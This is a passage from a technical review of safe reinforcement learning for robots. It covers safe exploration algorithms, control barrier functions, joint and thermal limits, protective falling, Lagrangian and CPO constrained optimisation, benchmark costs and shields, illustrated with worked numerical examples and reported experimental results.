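Here ℓ(a) is the lower bound on the safety of the recorded settings, L is a slope limit for states, and m is the furthest the arm can move before the next check. With ℓ(a) at 0.6, L at 2 and m at 0.05, the recorded state must be within 0.25 of the present one. If no recorded pair satisfies the condition, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining safety margin. This switch happens in time because the previous check allowed for movement of up to m. If the trial ends without a switch, the new settings are safe, and the algorithm begins a new local search around them.

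In the first simulated task, SafeOpt hardly improved on the initial controller in 200 trials. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came very close to the best controller identified by an exhaustive search. On average, 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe, and the few unsafe ones occurred in the local stage. In a harder path-following task, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 runs. A method that permits unsafe trials performed about as well but averaged more than 15 of them per run.

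Sukhija and colleagues then used the algorithm on a real robot arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never violated the safety limit, and the final controller tracked the path better than the manufacturer's. Three runs is a small sample, and the researchers had used a simulator to choose ranges for the kernel and other parameters. They note that the assumptions behind such safety guarantees are hard to verify in practice.

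GoSafeOpt also needs a limit that applies at every moment, such as a minimum distance from the wall. It doesn't work for a limit on a total that builds up during a movement. If a movement has already used 20 of an allowed 25, switching to a backup that normally adds 10 brings the total to 30, even though the backup alone is within the limit.

### A backup policy that takes over

A designer who has a reasonably safe backup policy may not need to map the safe region. The training program can let the agent learn freely and replace an action only when the backup policy would be clearly safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) develops this idea in an algorithm called SAILR.

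Let q(s, a) be the estimated probability that the agent will end up in an unsafe state if it takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy, with later failures discounted. Let q(s, backup) be the same probability if the backup policy also chooses the first action. The backup policy takes over when:

q(s, a) − q(s, backup) > η

The threshold η (eta) is the extra risk, relative to the backup policy, that the designer will accept at one step. This comparison matters in states that are already dangerous. Suppose the wearer of an exoskeleton trips, and the backup policy has a 40 per cent chance of a fall. A rule that blocks every action with a risk above 5 per cent would hand control to the backup, even if the agent had found an action with a 30 per cent risk. SAILR allows that action because it is safer than the backup.

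The learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns to avoid actions that the backup would replace, and can later work without the backup. Such a small penalty would often fail in an ordinary task, because the agent could make up for it with other rewards. It works here because every state offers at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention, and ordinary rewards are never negative, so the agent has no reason to end the episode early. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy in this modified task never triggers an intervention. They also show that this result can fail if some state offers no permitted action.

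If the risk estimates are accurate and the learning algorithm finds the best policy for the modified task, then:

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + η / (1 − γ)

The bound is useful only if η is very small. With γ at 0.99, an η of 0.01 adds 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 to the bound, which makes the bound useless because no probability exceeds 1. An η of 0.0001 adds only 0.01. The backup policy has to be safe when run from the start of the episode, but it doesn't have to be safe in every state or good at the task.

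Interventions also limit what the agent can learn. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to 2 / (1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. If γ is 0.99 and that probability is 5 per cent, the loss can be up to 10 points out of a possible 100.

In simulated tests with a point robot and a two-legged runner, SAILR violated limits far less often during training than three constrained methods, including CPO. On the runner, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations and a final return similar to CPO's. One version, which used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of the runner's body, had no violations in training. But its policy was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the backup, so a lack of violations in training doesn't show that a policy is safe on its own. The researchers suspect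 that the rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent couldn't learn to avoid interventions. A version that looked several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the backup.

Like the ROSARL proof, SAILR's mathematics assumes that every unsafe state ends the episode. The designer must also be able to estimate the backup's risk. Unlike PI-SRL, SAILR doesn't take over in every unfamiliar state, which gives the agent more freedom but makes it depend on these estimates.

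### Policies with many parameters

Algorithms that keep an explicit safe set can handle only a few parameters. GoSafeOpt tuned between two and four on the robot arm, while a neural-network policy may have many thousands. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by learning a model of how the system moves, along with the model's uncertainty, and using the model to evaluate whole policies.

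After each episode, ActSafe keeps every model that is still plausible given the data. It estimates a policy's cost as the highest expected total under any of these models. A new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy π′ that is already there:

pessimistic cost of π′ + difference between the two policies ≤ budget

The difference depends on how far apart the two policies' actions are in the states that π′ visits, and on how much extra cost that could cause. With a budget of 25 and a pessimistic cost of 18, a new policy would qualify with a difference of 5 but not 8.

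Like StageOpt, ActSafe expands the safe set before looking for reward. In the expansion stage, it chooses safe policies that should take the agent through states where the model is most uncertain. As and colleagues argue that a method that only pursues reward may never expand its safe set enough to include the best policy. They include CERL, the method that stayed within its budget throughout training in Safety Gym, in this category.

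To handle larger policies, ActSafe relaxes the safety requirement. It limits the expected total cost of an episode, as is usual in a CMDP, rather than constraining every state. It still needs at least one safe policy at the start, which may come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, and it assumes that the system's movements and costs change gradually. The safety guarantee applies only to an idealized version of the algorithm. A practical version can learn from camera images and, according to As and colleagues, had significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks, which is a weaker result than having none.

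*Safe meta-learning* tries to reduce the need to choose a kernel by hand. The program estimates the kernel from earlier, related tasks, such as sessions with previous wearers, and uses it to set the safety bounds for the next task. This can save trials because a well-chosen kernel lets the safe set expand faster. But the earlier tasks have to resemble the new one. If a new patient's safe range ends more abruptly than those of earlier patients, the bounds may be too narrow, and the program may certify a harmful setting as safe, just as it would with a slope limit that is too low.

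## How are a robot's own limits protected?

Safe exploration relies on prior knowledge, and the manufacturer's datasheet supplies much of what is needed to protect a robot's own body. It lists how far each joint can turn, how fast it may move and how much torque its motor can deliver. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) also limits each joint's acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Limiting jerk reduces vibration and makes the mechanical parts last longer. Robots can also hit themselves, overheat, wear out or fall over, and these dangers rarely have a single published limit.

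These dangers develop at different speeds. A joint can hit its stop within a few hundredths of a second, while a motor takes minutes to overheat and gears wear out over months. A program can catch the fast dangers by checking each command just before it reaches the motors. Heat and wear build up over thousands of individually harmless commands, so the policy has to learn to limit them.

### Braking before the stop

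The frame of the knee exoskeleton in the earlier example has a mechanical stop at 120 degrees. A program that only checks whether the angle is below 120 reacts too late, since a knee bending at 100 degrees a second covers the last degree in a hundredth of a second. A *control barrier function* solves this problem. It measures the remaining margin, h, and comes with a rule that the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to itself. For a knee at angle q:

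h = 120° − q

speed towards the stop ≤ α × h

With α at 2 per second, the knee may bend at up to 60 degrees per second when the margin is 30 degrees, 20 when it is 10, and 2 when it is 1. The permitted speed is zero at the stop, so the knee slows smoothly and never runs into it.

A motor can't change the knee's speed instantly, because its torque only sets the acceleration. Muraccioli and colleagues therefore turn the rule into a limit on acceleration. In its least cautious form, it reads:

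acceleration ≤ (λ²/4) × h − λ × speed

The number λ (lambda) determines how late and how hard the joint brakes. With λ at 4 per second, the formula enforces the same speed limit as before, twice the margin per second:

| Margin h | Speed towards the stop | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0°/s | 120°/s² |
| 30° | 30°/s | 0°/s² |
| 15° | 30°/s | −60°/s² |
| 7.5° | 15°/s | −30°/s² |
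| 0° | 0°/s | 0°/s² |

At a margin of 30 degrees and a speed of 30 degrees a second, the knee may keep its speed but not increase it. When the margin falls to 15 degrees, the knee has to brake, and from then on the margin and the speed both halve about every third of a second.

The guarantee holds only if the joint starts slowly enough and the motor is strong enough to brake as hard as the formula requires. For example, a knee moving at 30 degrees a second with a margin of 10 degrees is already over the limit of 20 degrees a second. Even with exactly the required braking, it touches the stop a second later, though at little more than 1 degree a second.

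Kiemel builds the limits into the actions instead of correcting them afterwards. At each time step, a program calculates the range of accelerations that keep a joint within its limits and leave at least one permitted way to continue. The policy's output selects a point within this range, so even the random actions of an untrained policy can't overload the joint. To prevent self-collisions, the program simulates the next movement followed by an emergency stop. If the simulation shows a collision, the robot carries out the stop that was checked one step earlier. This works for an arm bolted to a table but not for a walking robot, which falls over if it freezes in mid-stride.

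### Filtering every command

Braking one joint of a humanoid pulls on the others, so Acc-CBF-QP, a filter by Muraccioli and colleagues, treats all the joints together. The policy proposes a torque for every joint. The filter writes each limit on position, speed, torque and self-collision as an inequality in the joint accelerations. It then solves a *quadratic program*, which finds the accelerations that satisfy all the inequalities with the smallest squared deviation from the policy's command. Finally, it uses a model of the robot's masses to convert these accelerations into torques.

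One version of the filter keeps the torques as close as possible to those the policy proposed, and the other keeps the accelerations as close as possible to those the proposed torques would cause. Both pass the command on unchanged when no limit is near. The filter is fast enough for a walking robot. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, it ran 400 times a second and took about 0.35 milliseconds of the 2.5 available each time.

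Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm, using a policy that someone else had trained without safety limits. While the arm moved between two familiar targets, the filter changed its path by no more than half a millimetre beyond the policy's normal variation. They then started the arm in a posture the policy hadn't encountered in training. Without the filter, a joint went past its limit and the arm shut itself down, but with the filter the arm stayed within its limits.

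The walking policy on the H1 was a harder test, because its training already included limits on joint position and torque, enforced through Constraints as Terminations. On the real robot, it still broke some limit about ten times a second:

| Limit | Policy alone (violations per second) | With the torque version | With the acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
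| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92 per cent with the better version, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations, which a simple cap on each motor's torque should also achieve. Joint speed tests the filter better, because the policy hadn't trained with a speed limit and the filter had to enforce it alone. The torque version removed only a quarter of the speed violations, and the acceleration version had more of them than the unfiltered policy.

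In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation. The difference comes from the model of the robot, which is almost perfect in a simulator. The manufacturer's description of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could only partly correct it. If the masses are wrong, a torque slows a joint by more or less than calculated. The filter estimates the missing forces from the robot's movements, but the estimate lags when forces change suddenly, such as when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues think this delay probably contributed to the remaining speed violations.

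They also calculate that if the real acceleration differs from the intended one by at most e, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most e/λ. If λ is 4 and the error is at most 20 degrees per second squared, the excess is at most 5 degrees per second. The designer can allow for this by setting the limit 5 degrees per second lower, but only if the maximum error is known.

### Every joint safe, and the robot on the floor

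To stress the filter further, Muraccioli and colleagues sent aggressive speed commands to a simulated H1 in 200 trials per controller. A trial ended when the robot fell, exceeded a limit by a set amount, or reached 60 seconds. Without the filter, 84 per cent of trials ended because a joint passed its limit and the other 16 per cent because the robot hit itself. The median trial lasted 2.59 seconds. With the torque version of the filter, the median rose to 3.10 seconds, and all the trials ended in falls rather than broken limits.

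Trials with the filter lasted half a second longer only because it prevented the violations that would have stopped them, not because it improved the robot's balance. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after breaking limits, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one.

Protecting each joint doesn't protect the whole robot. The filter's limits don't cover balance, so a humanoid can fall over with every joint well inside its range. Whether a fall is better than an overextended joint depends on which part of the robot hits the floor. An overextended joint can also make a real robot shut down, and a humanoid that shuts down while walking will probably fall.

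The filter also sometimes found no solution on uneven ground. In the knee example, a joint that is 15 degrees from its stop and bending at 30 degrees a second must decelerate at 60 degrees per second squared. If the torque limit permits only 40, no command satisfies both limits. Such conflicts occurred in about 5 per cent of cases with the torque version and 11 per cent with the acceleration version.

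Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One makes every motor resist its current movement until a solution exists again, and the other temporarily returns control to the policy with its torques capped. Neither kept the robot up significantly longer than the other, and the median time was 10 to 11 seconds for all the controllers. A more principled option, which they leave for later, is to rank the limits so that less important ones are relaxed first.

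### Limits in training

A policy that has learned to stay within its limits needs fewer corrections. The four-legged robot that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained for work on the Moon shows, at least in simulation, how well training alone can keep a robot within its limits. The robot is a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back, and it must walk up to a target and place its hand there. Nobody can repair it on the Moon, and its motors lose heat slowly without air. The torque and joint-speed limits are therefore tighter than the motors need, to make them last longer and keep them cool.

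The researchers trained one policy with all the limits and another without the soft ones, then ran each on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds. The table gives the share of time that each policy spent beyond a limit:

| Limit | All limits in training | No soft limits in training |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque (35 newton-metres) | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed (30 radians per second) | 0% | 4.89% |
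| Body speed (0.25 metres per second) | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their normal posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Foot catching on an obstacle | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slipping under load | 2.52% | 4.27% |

Training nearly eliminated the violations that wear out motors. The robot broke its body-speed limit more often because that limit conflicted with the task. Some targets were 2.5 metres away, and to reach them in the ten seconds allowed, the robot had to walk at the limit of 0.25 metres a second throughout or exceed it. Steeper ground made little difference to motor torque but increased the share of time the robot spent above the speed limit to about 15 per cent.

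The hard limits covered falls, foot impacts above 150 newtons and contact with anything but the feet. The fully trained policy never broke one in the 5,000 runs, but those runs add up to only 14 hours of operation, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as one violation about every four and a half hours. The table doesn't show how far the robot exceeded a limit, as Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out. A real robot may also break limits more often than a simulated one. The H1 policy broke its torque limit 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the real machine.

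Training on a real robot can wear it out. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for a tracked rescue rover that had to learn to drive over a wooden pallet by tilting its four flippers. The researchers used a deliberately pessimistic simulator, which may reject a safe way of driving but should never accept an unsafe one. It rejected any attempt in which the rover tipped over, hit the ground hard or struck something with a sensor. The rover learned in the simulator first, then tried new settings on the real pallet only after each had passed in the simulator.

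When the researchers removed the safety requirement in simulation, the share of safe attempts fell to almost zero while the reward rose. The rover crossed the pallet faster by slamming into the ground. With the requirement in place, two rounds of ten real attempts raised the average reward from 0.73 to 0.85. The method protects the rover only against failures that the simulator covers, and its builders had to estimate weights and friction by hand.

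### Heat and worn motors

Overheating is difficult to learn from because motors heat up slowly. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the Go2 robot. If a motor produces an extra 10 watts of heat, its temperature rises by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. A training episode ends long before the consequences of a bad gait appear. The robot shuts down as soon as any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C, so even an efficient gait can cause a shutdown if it overworks a single joint.

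One approach applies the idea of a barrier to temperature. The reward in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) falls when a motor warms up faster than its remaining margin allows:

rate of warming ≤ γ × (60 °C − temperature)

Here γ is a rate like α in the knee example, not a discount factor. Ségas and colleagues cite a test in which a reward of this type let a smaller robot carry 3 kilograms for 27 minutes instead of 7. But the robot moved cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) attributes this caution to the large weights that such penalties usually need. Its solution is to train an ordinary walking policy, then a second policy that adjusts the first one's commands to keep the motors cool.

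Ségas and colleagues base their penalty on predicted motor temperatures rather than current ones. They fitted a thermal model to more than eight hours of recordings from a real robot. Given the average torques and joint speeds over one second of walking, the model predicts the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot walked like that indefinitely. The prediction changes as soon as the gait does, so the policy gets feedback within a stride instead of after half an hour. The penalty depends mainly on the motors predicted to get hottest. Training with it led the robot to walk on straighter legs, which reduces the load on the knees.

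The researchers then loaded a real Go2 with 5 kilograms and had it walk at one metre a second. With an ordinary learned policy, it overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature, even though the room was warmer. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, without the load, the new policy increased the distance from 6.2 to 11.2 kilometres. Few protections for a robot's body have such clear evidence from real hardware. But the policy never measures temperature, so it can't respond if a motor is unusually hot for a reason the model leaves out.

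Some wear is unavoidable, and a policy trained on a new robot may fail once a motor weakens. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give the policy an estimate of how much strength each joint has left. In simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot, with badly worn motors, this policy achieved a return of 40.50, compared with 3.94 for a policy trained only on healthy motors. The method makes a sudden failure less likely, but it doesn't slow the wear.

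### Learning to fall

Since neither filters nor training prevents every fall, some researchers train robots to fall with less damage. People put out their hands to protect their heads, but a humanoid's hands are among its most fragile and expensive parts. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) add that a person can sacrifice an arm to save the head, whereas a robot with any broken joint has to stop and wait for repair. When they rewarded a simulated robot for bracing with its arms, it pushed its arms out straight, which would probably break a real robot's joints. When they penalized impacts and joint overload instead, the robot learned to bend each arm into a triangle that spreads the force.

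*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a protective policy with a program that predicts falls, trained on tens of thousands of simulated stumbles. The program gives about 0.4 seconds' warning before the robot hits the ground and mistakes 0.06 per cent of stable moments for falls. When it predicts a fall, the protective policy takes over. That policy's penalty for an impact is weighted by body part, at 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso and thighs.

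In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy reduced the peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls, and the head or hands hit something in 0.7 per cent of falls instead of 99 per cent. A fairer comparison is with a standard emergency mode in which the motors only resist movement. Compared with this mode, the policy reduced the peak force by 59 per cent and the peak impulse, which measures the jolt to the whole body, by 18 per cent. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy shielded the head and hands, and the impulse was 22 per cent lower than in the emergency mode. The researchers measured only the impulse on the real robot, so the large reductions in force come from simulation. The method works only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs tend to do the most damage.

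Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, also weighted the body parts, giving the battery on a simulated robot's back five times the weight of every other part. This reduced the force on the battery in the worst 5 per cent of falls from at least 3,322 newtons to at least 811. They then repeatedly knocked over a real 16-kilogram robot with a stick, and it showed no noticeable damage. Padding also helps. The humanoid in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) wore soft protectors and learned to absorb forward falls with its knees and arms, and it came through repeated trials without structural damage.

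A robot that falls also has to get back up, so *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trains a single policy for both falling and standing up. Unlike most earlier methods for falling, it uses perception of the ground.

A robot that can't complete a movement can sometimes land on its feet instead of falling. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a humanoid three policies for a somersault: one completes the flip, one abandons it and tries to land feet first, and one protects the head and hands in a fall. Fifty times a second, a predictor estimates the chance that the flip can continue for a short while without a fall. If this chance drops to 20 per cent or less, the landing policy takes over, provided that its own estimated chance of avoiding a fall is above 87 per cent. Otherwise the robot falls protectively. The researchers chose the 20 per cent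 threshold so that no more than 1 per cent of good flips trigger a false alarm.

When Ju and colleagues severely disturbed the simulated robot, the flip policy succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts, and the robot hit its head in 62 per cent. From similar situations, the landing policy kept the robot upright 62 per cent of the time, and the falling policy kept its head off the ground 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested the predictors and the complete system in side flips on a real LimX Oli humanoid. They also trained one network to do all three tasks, with a single penalty weight to balance the flip against the damage. With this network, the robot completed fewer flips and hit its head harder than with the three separate policies.

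## How is an agent held to limits set by people and surroundings?

The humanoids in the last experiments learned to protect their heads and hands, but nothing in their training would stop one from falling on a bystander. To prevent that, a designer has to define a cost that measures danger to the bystander and choose a limit for it, since the limit isn't listed in any datasheet. The learning algorithm then has to keep the policy within that limit. Some algorithms limit only the average cost, while others check every step but need a model of the robot and its surroundings.

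### Putting a price on the cost

The *Lagrangian method* charges the agent a price, λ (lambda), for each unit of cost. The agent then maximizes a single score:

score = return − λ × cost

Training repeats three steps:

1. Keep the price fixed and improve the policy's score.
2. Run the policy for some episodes and measure its average cost.
3. Raise the price if the average cost exceeds the budget. Otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

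The Lagrange multiplier acts as a penalty weight in the reward, but the designer chooses only the constraint limit, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor knows two policies. The fast one earns 10 and has a cost of 30, and the slow one earns 6 and has a cost of 5. The budget is 20, so the fast policy is over it and the slow one leaves 15 unused. If the robot uses the fast policy for a share p of its trips, it meets the budget exactly when:

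30p + 5(1 − p) = 20, so p = 0.6

This mixture earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, the most the robot can earn within the budget. The fast policy earns 4 more than the slow one and incurs 25 more in cost, so their scores are equal at a price of 4/25 = 0.16. The fast policy scores higher below that price, and the slow one scores higher above it.

The table shows the method starting with a penalty weight of zero. After each round, the weight rises by 0.005 for every unit over the budget or falls by 0.005 for every unit under it.

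| Round | Price | Score of fast policy | Score of slow policy | Robot's choice | Cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | +10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 5.75 | Fast | +10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7 | 5.5 | Fast | +10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 5.25 | Fast | +10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 | Slow | −15 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 6.25 | 5.375 | Fast | +10 |
| 7 | 0.175 | 4.75 | 5.125 | Slow | −15 |

The price then returns to 0.10, and rounds 3 to 7 repeat indefinitely. The robot goes fast in three of these five rounds, which matches the 60 per cent in the best mixture.

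The average cost is now exactly 20, but 60 per cent of the trips have a cost of 30. As with the exoskeleton that tossed a coin before each walk, this may be acceptable for wear on the robot's wheels but not for bumps into patients. Also, if training stops after round 6, the finished policy is the fast one, and every later trip is over budget.

A neural network changes more gradually than this robot, but its cost also swings around the budget. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed such swings in PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for cost to the widely used learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). Compared with CPO, it spent more of its training far above the budget and more of it far below. Another version, which also reacts to how long the cost has been over budget and how quickly it is changing, went far over budget less often.

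The Lagrangian method needs only a cost signal and enough episodes to measure the average cost, without a model of the environment. But some of those episodes will break the limit, and the method doesn't guarantee how many.

### Limiting every update

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, is designed to keep the agent close to the budget throughout training. Joshua Achiam and three colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Ji and colleagues call it the first general-purpose method of its kind guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every update.

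CPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses them to estimate the return and cost of similar policies. These estimates become unreliable for policies that behave very differently, so CPO considers only a *trust region* around the current policy, πₖ. It then solves:

maximize over π:  J(π)

subject to:  C(π) ≤ d  and  D(πₖ, π) ≤ δ

As before, J is the expected return, C the expected cost and d the budget. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average, and δ is the size of the trust region. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as much as possible, regardless of the return.

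Like the Lagrangian method, CPO needs no model and limits only the average cost. Its guarantee also weakens in practice, because the program solves a simpler approximation of the exact problem, which sometimes produces a bad update. In Ji and colleagues' tests on 20 simulated navigation tasks, CPO's average cost exceeded the budget of 25 on 12 tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO's cost fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's, but often around a level that was over the budget. CPO stayed within the budget on all six simpler tasks with a speed limit.

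### When the budget is zero

A budget of 25 makes no sense for injuries, so a designer might set it to zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains why both methods then work badly. A cost can't be negative, so it can never fall below a budget of zero, and the Lagrangian penalty weight can only rise. The agent may behave unsafely for a long time if the weight starts too low, and it remains overcautious if the weight climbs too high.

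CPO has a different problem because it spends much of its training on recovery steps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for entering a room with a vase in it, and at first it walks into the vase about half the times it enters and around it the other half. The quickest way to reduce the cost is to stay out of the room, so a recovery step makes the robot enter less often. The robot ends up safe but fails to earn the reward, though it could have learned to enter and walk around the vase. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO fails in this way on a problem with the same structure.

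SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. If an update could remove at most 4 units of cost and β is 0.75, it must remove at least 3. The algorithm uses the remaining freedom to increase the return, so the robot can keep entering the room while it learns to avoid the vase. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version provably reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee, which covers only small improvements from one update to the next.

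They tested the method on seven simulated tasks with a budget of zero, training for 20 million steps each time. The table compares the finished policies with those of CPO. A safe episode has no violations.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | SB-TRPO: return | CPO: safe episodes | CPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point robot, push a box | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
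| Car, push a box | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car, reach goals | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

CPO has a negative return on five of the seven tasks, so much of its safety comes from not doing the task. SB-TRPO does every task to some extent, but on the hardest one about a third of its episodes include a violation. Its average cost on that task is 18. Since the other two thirds of the episodes have no cost, those with violations must average about 53. A policy can therefore meet the customary limit of 25 on average while violating constraints in about a third of its episodes.

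Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and recommend adding a run-time safeguard before using the policy. Other methods also fell well short of perfect safety on the harder tasks. Violations are rare, so a batch of episodes contains little information about how to avoid them.

### What the benchmark costs stand for

The tasks in that table come from Safety-Gymnasium, which extends Safety Gym, the suite by Ray and colleagues. The original suite has five kinds of danger, which Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning* lists as hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and gremlins (moving objects). Ji and colleagues added speed limits, walls and limits on the fingers of a robot hand. They don't sort these costs by whom they protect, but the descriptions allow a rough sorting:

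| Cost | What triggers it | Whom or what it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Entering a dangerous area | Mainly the robot |
| Finger limits | Bending a joint outside a set range | The robot |
| Speed limit | Moving too fast | Either, depending on why the limit exists |
| Pillars | Touching a large fixed obstacle | Both |
| Gremlins | Touching a moving object | Mainly the surroundings |
| Vases | Touching or moving a fragile object | The surroundings |
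| Walls | Crossing a boundary | A rule about where the robot may go |
| Wrong buttons | Pressing a button that isn't the goal | A rule about the task |

Several of these costs don't represent damage. One finger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but the benchmark assigns a cost beyond 10 degrees, so most violations wouldn't harm the joint. The gremlins are the closest thing to a person, but they don't flinch, change their minds or get hurt. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the suite doesn't fully include human-centred limits. Its scores are useful for measuring how well an algorithm stays within a given numerical limit, but they don't show how safe a robot would be near people.

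### Checking every step with a shield

An injury limit has to hold at every step. One way to enforce it is with a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the approach, describes two forms. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. The post-shield is easier to add to an existing program, but it can interfere with learning, so the program must credit the reward to the action the robot carried out, even if the agent proposed a different one.

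To build a shield, the designer supplies a model that lists the states, the actions and their possible results, and marks the unsafe states. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose the delivery robot moves along a row of numbered cells towards a person in cell 10. Its speed is 0 to 3 cells per step, and it can change its speed by 1 at the start of each step.

- In cell 9 at speed 2 or 3, or in cell 8 at speed 3, the robot hits the person on the next step even if it brakes. The program marks these states as dangerous.
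- In cell 7 at speed 3, braking takes the robot to cell 9 at speed 2, which is already dangerous. The program marks this state too.
- In cell 6 at speed 3, the robot can brake to cell 8 at speed 2, then to cell 9 at speed 1, and then stop. This state is safe.

No other states lead unavoidably to a dangerous one, so the program stops. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. If the person may also move, the program assumes the worst possible movement each time. The shield guarantees that the robot never reaches an unsafe state, during or after training, as long as the model is correct and the robot starts in a safe state.

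In one simulated test, a drone delivered packages while a second drone moved around the same area. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone.

Assuming the worst can also leave the robot with no safe action. A person in a narrow corridor could step in front of it at any moment, so a strict shield might not let it move at all. Designers can use a *probabilistic* shield instead, which allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most ε (epsilon), provided that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The program calculates this smallest risk one step at a time:

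smallest risk in s over h steps = the minimum, over all actions, of the average smallest risk in the next state over h − 1 steps

The limit ε applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over several decisions can exceed it. If a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of a collision and ε is 0.1, the shield allows it whenever the remaining steps can be safe. An agent that takes the action four times in a row then has a 34 per cent chance of a collision. A stricter rule could track the risks already taken, but it is harder to compute and tends to be overcautious.

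Allowing a little risk can still increase the reward. In a second test, wind could blow the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent at each step. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, and it learned faster than the unshielded drone. With ε at zero, it flew all the way around the buildings and received less reward.

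The model is the weak point in every case. Some programs can handle billions of states by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, but modeling real surroundings may take far more. A shield that keeps a robot away from people also can't help if the robot's camera system misclassifies a person as an object.

### Moving along the boundary

A robot arm's position and speed vary continuously, so a list of states becomes unmanageable. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) uses formulas instead. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes and improves the method.

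Each limit takes the form k(s) ≤ 0. For a hand that must stay above a table, k is the minimum height minus the hand's actual height. ATACOM adds a quantity μ, the remaining margin, so that:

k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

All the combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. On this surface k can't be positive, so the limit always holds. ATACOM converts each of the agent's actions into a movement along the surface. The margin changes at the rate:

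rate of change of μ = (e^(βμ) − 1) × u

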